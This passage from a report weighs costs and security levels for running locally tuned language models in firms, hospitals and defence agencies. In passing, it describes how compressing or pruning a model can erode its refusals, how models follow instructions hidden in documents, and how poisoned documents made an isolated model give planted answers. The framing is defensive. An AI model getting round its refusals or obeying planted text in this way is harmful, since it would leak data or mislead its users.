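The firm's clients may decide whether it can use a Chinese model. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendation is not law, but a firm that designs bridges for public bodies could find such a ban in its next contract. Choosing the best American model instead would have meant giving up 84 days of progress on 3 December, by Raschka's measure.

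The time needed to replace a model later varies. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other models almost immediately. A buyer may not know that a finished system is built on another company's model. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised it. The firm should therefore ask any vendor of a finished system which base model it uses.

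### What isolation costs in security

An air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but it also delays security fixes and keeps out people who could help. These delays have become more dangerous because AI can work out an attack from a published fix. Lee (2026) tested this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using the Firefox browser, whose developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Because its weights are public, an attacker can run it privately, where no provider would notice the misuse.

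A new fix waits six months on average with yearly updates and 15 days with monthly ones. An attacker still has to get the attack across the air gap, for example in a client's PDF. Lee's test covered only Firefox, so the cost of attacking a PDF reader or an inference server may differ, but the result strengthens the case for bringing in urgent fixes before the monthly batch.

Monitoring suffers more, because the half post in the budget covers 1,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so nobody is watching almost 89% of the time. Covering every hour would take at least 4.4 full-time posts and cost about $526,000, more than everything else in the air-gapped budget combined. An outside company can watch hundreds of clients with one night shift, but only if it can receive their logs. Automatic alarms inside the room can cover some of the unwatched hours, as long as they can alert someone outside it.

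After a break-in, outside specialists cannot connect to the server remotely. They have to travel to the site, work under escort and put their tools through the same import checks as any other software. They may have to leave their copies of the disks behind, because these contain the adapter. The firm can save time by agreeing terms with a specialist company in advance and keeping a set of approved tools in the room.

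Some evidence suggests that local systems are not safer by default. The 2026 edition of the Ponemon Institute's yearly data breach study, sponsored by IBM, covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that on-premises systems had more breaches than private, public or hybrid clouds. This may partly reflect how many organisations have on-premises systems, since the study includes only breached organisations and so does not measure the risk of using each type.

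The average breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The air-gapped level costs the firm $195,000 a year more than the access-control level, before counting users' time, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one average breach about every 25 years. The average is only a rough guide for a firm of 400 people, because a breach might cost far less, or might drive away the client that keeps the firm in business.

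### Staff who use other tools

If the approved model is slow, old or at the far end of the building, an engineer can paste the problem into a chatbot on a phone. IBM calls the use of AI tools without the employer's approval "shadow AI". In its study of 600 breached organisations, one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect such use (IBM, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the 2026 study, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled, to 43%.

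Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the 43% figure does not apply to companies in general. An incident "involving" shadow AI may also have had another main cause. But the increase between two studies of similar size and design is large enough to take seriously.

IBM's figures do not show whether strict controls drive people to unapproved AI tools, known as shadow AI. More than two thirds of the organisations in its 2026 study had no governance processes to limit shadow AI. In IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 97% of those with an AI-related security incident said they had lacked proper AI access controls. So the problem is common where controls are weak, but it could be worse where they are strict and the approved tool is poor. Showing that would require comparing similar organisations with different rules.

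The heaviest users probably deserve the most attention. *Shadow AI Is a Concentration Problem, and Broad Policy Misses It* (Schulze, 2026) describes data from Akamai in which the top 5% of users ran AI at 12 times the rate of other staff. At the same ratio, 20 people at the firm would account for 39% of all use. Akamai sells security products, and its customers may not be typical. The heaviest users lose the most from a ten-minute walk, so the firm should ask them what they need before it moves the model into a locked room.

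### Ways to reduce the cost

**Scrubbing what goes to the cloud.** A firm can sometimes use a closed model without showing it anything confidential. *SABLE*, a system for designing analogue circuits, does this for engineers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with chip factories. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software on the engineers' own machine describes the circuit to a cloud model, with neutral names in place of confidential ones.
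2. The model proposes new values for certain components.
3. The local software checks that the proposal contains only permitted variables and plain numbers, and then runs a simulation.
4. It sends back the scores and a short list of measurements, and the model tries again.

In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 11 models on two tasks. Seven tuned an oscillator successfully, and four completed a harder amplifier design within 15 rounds. All the models worked behind the same filter, so the comparison shows that scrubbed information can be enough, but not how much scrubbing reduces quality. When the researchers removed individual types of feedback, the search got worse or the specification became weaker, so a stricter filter would reduce quality.

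The protection comes mainly from fixed lists of what may leave the machine. A second filter searches free text for confidential names, but it can miss names that match none of its patterns. Li and Kim assume that the provider may study everything it receives but does not break into the engineers' computers. Even then, the provider might infer some of the factory's secrets by combining many measurements. Li and Kim do not claim a formal proof of safety, and they recommend local models where stronger confidentiality is needed.

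The engineering firm could use the same method to optimise a beam, sending the lengths and loads without the client's name or the location. The method would not work for summarising a confidential contract, because the model would need the text of the contract.

Compressing the firm's local model to 4 bits per parameter lets it fit on one GPU instead of several. This saves a limited amount, because the main server accounts for only $40,000 of a yearly budget of at least $205,000. Compression is more valuable for running a larger model on the same hardware.

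Compressing a model can also weaken its defences. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that rounding errors build up from layer to layer and can magnify a small, deliberate change to the input until the model does something it would otherwise refuse to do. Pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, may remove those behind the model's refusals while leaving its fluency intact. Physical faults also matter more, because flipping a single bit in a 4-bit model can change a weight by half or reverse its sign. Attackers can sometimes cause such flips by disturbing neighbouring memory cells.

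The firm can limit the harm by having the document store check each user's permissions instead of relying on the model to refuse. Even if a compressed model is easier to persuade, it can't reveal files the user isn't allowed to see, because it never receives them. The compressed model may also be easier to mislead with instructions hidden in a document, so the firm should run its security tests on that version as well as the original.

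**Renting an isolated cloud region.** Some cloud providers run data centres without a connection to the public internet, such as the one where Microsoft installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. The customer gets a closed model without buying GPUs, and the provider's staff maintain the system and can monitor it overnight. Access to a closed model removes part of the quality gap, but someone still has to carry new models into the region, so the models there can fall behind the public versions.

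The customer also has to trust the provider's administrators and everyone with physical access to the machines. Confidential computing reduces the risk from administrators more than the risk from people with physical access. An isolated region may not help the engineering firm at all, because a contract that forbids sharing drawings with third parties applies to a cloud company whether or not its data centre is connected to the internet.

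## How should an organisation choose a level?

The right level depends on how much harm a leak would do, who is likely to try to get the data, what the law requires and what the organisation can afford. Several published scales help with parts of this decision, but they rank different things, so the same system can rank high on one and low on another.

### Ranking by attacker

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a system by the strongest class of attacker it would probably stop. RAND defines five such classes, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and each can do everything the classes below it can.

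| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | Hardware keys, guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme, approval by several people, sweeps for hidden devices |
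| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, no devices near the servers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

They then listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each countermeasure went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if an attack scored 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 2 for crime syndicates, the defence against it belonged in SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for states, so a firm that doesn't expect a state agency to target it can give those eight a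 low priority.

The scores are informed opinion, not measurements. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked for frontier AI companies and only two specialised in insider threats. Most commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND's figures are rough averages of their answers. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks but differed widely about break-ins, leaked signals, supply chains and recruited staff. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state agency. RAND's advice on logins is therefore better supported than its advice on shielding and isolated networks.

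The three levels in this report only partly match RAND's. The access-control level uses multi-factor login from SL1 and, ideally, hardware keys from SL2. The physical-restriction level combines guards from SL2, approval by several people from SL3 and a device ban from SL4. Like SL5, the air-gapped level uses an isolated network, but SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, and RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could achieve it. RAND's levels are cumulative and SL2 requires security reviews by outsiders, so an air-gapped firm that never commissions one does not meet SL2 or any level above it.

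RAND does not count insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A firm that worries about an engineer leaving for a competitor needs measures from SL3, even if crime syndicates are unlikely to target it.

RAND wrote its scale for companies that develop frontier models. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not the confidentiality of training data or the misuse of legitimate access, so a model can meet SL3 and still output a client's phone number to any employee who enters the right prompt. RAND also assumes weights far larger than the firm's adapter.

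*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, is closer to the firm's problem. It applies the same method to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attacks and five levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Much like the firm's bids, this know-how is small and scattered across documents, messages and people's heads. The report mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person or system holds. It leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

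### Ranking by data or connection

FIPS 199, a US federal standard from 2004, ranks data by the harm a security failure would cause. An agency separately rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (freedom from unauthorised changes) and availability. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system and determines which set of NIST's controls the agency starts from.

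The engineering firm might rate its design files moderate for confidentiality, low for availability and high for integrity, because a wrong load limit could kill people. Under FIPS 200 the whole system would then count as high. That overall rating might lead a buyer to choose an air gap, which does little to prevent a wrong load limit. The firm should keep the three ratings separate and ask which measures protect integrity.

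The US defence impact levels rank cloud services by the data they may hold. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or government policy requires people to protect. Level 5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The Pentagon no longer uses Levels 1 and 3. A task force plans to map Level 6 onto SL5 in later versions of its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but approval at Level 6 does not amount to SL5. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with methods unknown to the public.

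The C0 to C4 regimes of Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe how a system is connected:

- C0 runs in the cloud.
- C1 runs locally and can fall back on the cloud.
- C2 runs entirely locally and synchronises at set times.
- C3 has no routine two-way connection and takes updates through controlled channels.
- C4 is air-gapped.

The regimes are not presented as a strict scale, because a C0 and a C1 system can have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. They also do not cover locks and guards. At the firm, the access-control and physical-restriction levels are both closest to C2, because a badge reader on the door does not change the network. The regimes are more useful for planning updates than for judging how safe a system is.

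### Where the law decides

For some organisations, a legal duty sets a minimum before any weighing of costs begins.

A defence contractor that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the US Department of War has to meet NIST SP 800-171. Its second revision has 110 controls, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). They include multi-factor login, escorts for visitors and limits on who can enter, but not an air gap. A contractor can therefore meet them at the access-control level if it also locks the server room. It should treat an adapter trained on CUI as CUI, since a user may be able to extract the CUI from it.

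The programme for checking compliance, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is changing. Its Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and its Level 2 has the 110 controls. The second phase, due in November 2026, would have required many contractors to pay an outside assessor, but the department suspended it on 13 July. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses from industry, more than half in favour of the pause, and that critics objected most to the burden on small businesses. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes.

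The pause changes who checks the controls, but the controls still apply. Contractors still assess themselves, and the government does its own evaluations. The law firm Troutman (2026) advises contractors not to relax, because the contract clause that requires the controls, DFARS 252.204-7012, remains enforceable.

Stricter rules may follow for companies that build or host AI for the department. The United States Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, including their weights and training data. The requirements must be proportional to the risk of theft or tampering, and the Secretary must weigh them against how much they would slow development. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress wants the framework to extend existing programmes such as CMMC, which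 is awkward while CMMC is being reformed. An engineering firm that uses a model only for its own work would fall outside the section, because the department does not acquire that model.

**Nuclear operators.** In the United States, the details of how a plant is guarded count as Safeguards Information. A federal rule, 10 CFR 73.22, lets operators process this information on a stand-alone computer, but forbids connecting that computer to a network that unauthorised people can access. A model tuned on guard plans therefore needs security very close to the air-gapped level. Another rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency functions. A model that only answers questions about maintenance manuals may fall outside both rules if it isn't connected to those systems.

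The contents of the training data still matter. El-Khatib and Madani (2026) warn in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* that attackers who query a plant's AI models could reconstruct reactor load profiles or equipment wear patterns, which may be restricted information. They base this on attacks against other kinds of model, not on a case at a plant.

**Hospitals.** Health-data law rarely specifies a security level. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires a hospital to analyse its risks and adopt reasonable and appropriate safeguards, including access controls and audit records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk and lets an organisation consider cost. Both allow a hospital to use an outside provider under a suitable contract. Some hospital systems will also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds record-keeping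 and cybersecurity duties. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

No official list of controls for a privately tuned language model exists yet. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including adapting and using a language model. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An organisation that wants to follow NIST today has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

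### A method in four steps

1. **Rate the data.** Sort the files into groups and rate each group for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model needs the protection of the most sensitive file in its training set or document store.
2. **Name the attacker.** Decide who would want each group of files and could plausibly get them. A departing employee and a foreign intelligence agency call for different measures.
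3. **Check the law and the contracts.** These set the minimum.
4. **Compare the loss avoided with the added cost.** Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a serious leak at the current level and p₂ the chance at a higher one. Let L be the loss from a leak, and C₁ and C₂ the yearly costs of the two levels, including users' time. The higher level pays for itself if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C₂ − C₁.

Nobody knows p₁ or p₂ precisely, so it is easier to rearrange the formula to find how far the chance of a leak would have to fall, and then judge whether a fall that large is believable.

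### The engineering firm

Suppose 40 of the firm's 400 staff work with files that would do real damage if they leaked. Moving everyone into a locked room would cost about $1 million a year in lost time, so the firm would realistically choose between a single access-controlled system and adding a second, more secure system for those 40. On the budgets in the previous section, the second system costs $290,000 with physical restriction or $400,000 with an air gap, plus $100,000 for the users' time. Sharing staff between the two systems would reduce the total cost.

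| Second system for 40 people | Extra yearly cost | Fall needed if a leak costs $5 million | Fall needed if a leak costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-restriction | $390,000 | 7.8 percentage points | 0.78 points |
| Air-gapped | $500,000 | 10 percentage points | 1 point |

If a leak would cost the firm $5 million, the locked room pays for itself only if the firm would otherwise expect a leak at least every 13 years and the room would prevent all of them. That is hard to believe for a firm with hardware keys and no powerful enemies. If a leak would cost $50 million, which might end the firm, the room is justified if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by less than one percentage point. Once the firm has paid for the room, a further fall of only 0.22 points justifies the air gap. So a firm with good reason to build the room will often have good reason to add the air gap too,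 if it fears remote intruders and not only its own staff.

The firm can also leave the most sensitive files out of every model. This costs nothing in equipment and removes the risk of a leak through a model, but the 40 people lose the model's help with those files. If their time is worth $60 an hour, the air-gapped system has to save each of them 50 minutes a day over 250 working days to cover its $500,000. Few firms will know whether their system saves that much. A sensible start is to run one model at the access-control level, tune it on files that all staff may read, and have the document store check each person's permissions. The firm can then add a second system when a client's contract requires one or when the 40 people can show how much a model would help them with the sensitive files.

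### A hospital

Suppose a hospital's 1,000 clinicians want a model that summarises records and drafts discharge letters. The hospital would rate confidentiality and integrity high, because a leak can't be undone and a wrong dose in a summary or letter could kill a patient. It might rate availability moderate, since doctors can write the letters themselves. The most likely attackers are extortion gangs and staff who look up the records of a neighbour or celebrity.

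A locked room for users would not work for the hospital. If each clinician lost ten minutes a day to this, it would cost $2.5 million a year at $60 an hour, and a doctor on a night shift can't leave the ward to ask about a patient. The hospital should lock up the server instead. Staff could log in with smart cards at terminals on the ward, and the software could retrieve only the records of patients in their care. A doctor could override this restriction in an emergency, and someone would review every override afterwards. These controls help stop employees from looking up records out of curiosity, which an air gap would not do.

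The hospital should also keep identifiable records out of the training set and tune only for style and vocabulary. If a dozen researchers need a model trained on genetic records, the hospital can run a second one for them at the physical-restriction level. For so few people, the daily trip would cost about $30,000 a year.

### A defence agency

The rules on handling classified files already determine which networks and rooms an agency may use, but the agency still has to decide how many systems to run. A single system holding files of every classification would need the highest level of protection throughout, and staff without the highest clearance could use it only if the software never showed them anything they are not allowed to see.

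The usual alternative is a separate document store for each classification. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, objects that separate stores duplicate data and lose context. He prefers a single index of labelled passages, filtered by each user's access rights, but warns that a search error could give an analyst a summary of a document above their clearance.

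The agency could combine the two approaches by running separate systems for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, where one wrong label would do the most harm, and filtering by label within each system. It can copy unclassified documents into the secret system to give analysts there the wider context, but nothing should flow back without review. The unclassified model can stay at the access-control level and receive frequent updates, though the classified models will probably lag behind it.

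### Is a single ladder the right tool?

The hospital's solution fits none of the three levels exactly, because it keeps the server in a locked space but lets users work outside it. Scales that run from weak to strong often have this problem, since attacks can't all be ranked in a single order. An attacker who reaches one unguarded copy of the weights can bypass every other protection. RAND says of its own scale that extra protection against malicious code does not make up for weak protection against break-ins or bribery.

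In an experiment by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, isolating a model did not protect it from false information in documents that the operator had let in. They ran the model with a local document store on a small computer cut off from the network, and gave it a batch of validly signed documents that contained false passages. The model had previously answered 30 test questions correctly. With the false passages, it answered none of them correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Of these 14, 13 also passed the system's checks on whether the documents supported them.

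For the engineering firm, a rough profile of the three levels might look like this, assuming hardware keys throughout:

| Attack | Access-control | Physical-restriction | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phished password | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Remote intruder who exploits a software flaw | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Break-in at the server | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Bribed administrator | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
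| Poisoned document from a subcontractor | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Extraction prompts from an authorised user | Weak | Weak | Weak |

A firm mainly worried about the risks in the last two rows of the table gains almost nothing by moving up a level. It would do better to spend the money on checking where documents come from and separating its compartments.

RAND's levels also group together attackers who have little in common. SL3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders because stopping either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An organisation that is worried about only one of them but implements all of SL3 pays for defences against both.

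A ladder of fixed levels is useful because it gives people a common way to discuss security. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that this makes them easier to tailor, but notes that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. These differences matter when other people depend on an organisation's security. A client can write "air-gapped, with no physical connection to any outside network" into a contract and send someone to check, but few clients could assess 38 separate scores.

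RAND advises organisations to put one level properly in place before spending on the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for measures that take years to prepare, which an organisation in a hurry may have to start early. The firm would therefore fix its service accounts and old backups before hiring a builder for the secured room.

The firm can use the level as shorthand for a profile like the one above. A contract should state both the level and the measures that the client cares about, such as who may copy the adapter and how many people must approve each copy. When the firm has money for one more improvement, it should look first at the weakest row of the profile that a likely attacker could use. For example, if a single administrator at an air-gapped site holds both the rack key and the decryption key, transferring one of them to a colleague will improve security more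 than installing a thicker door.
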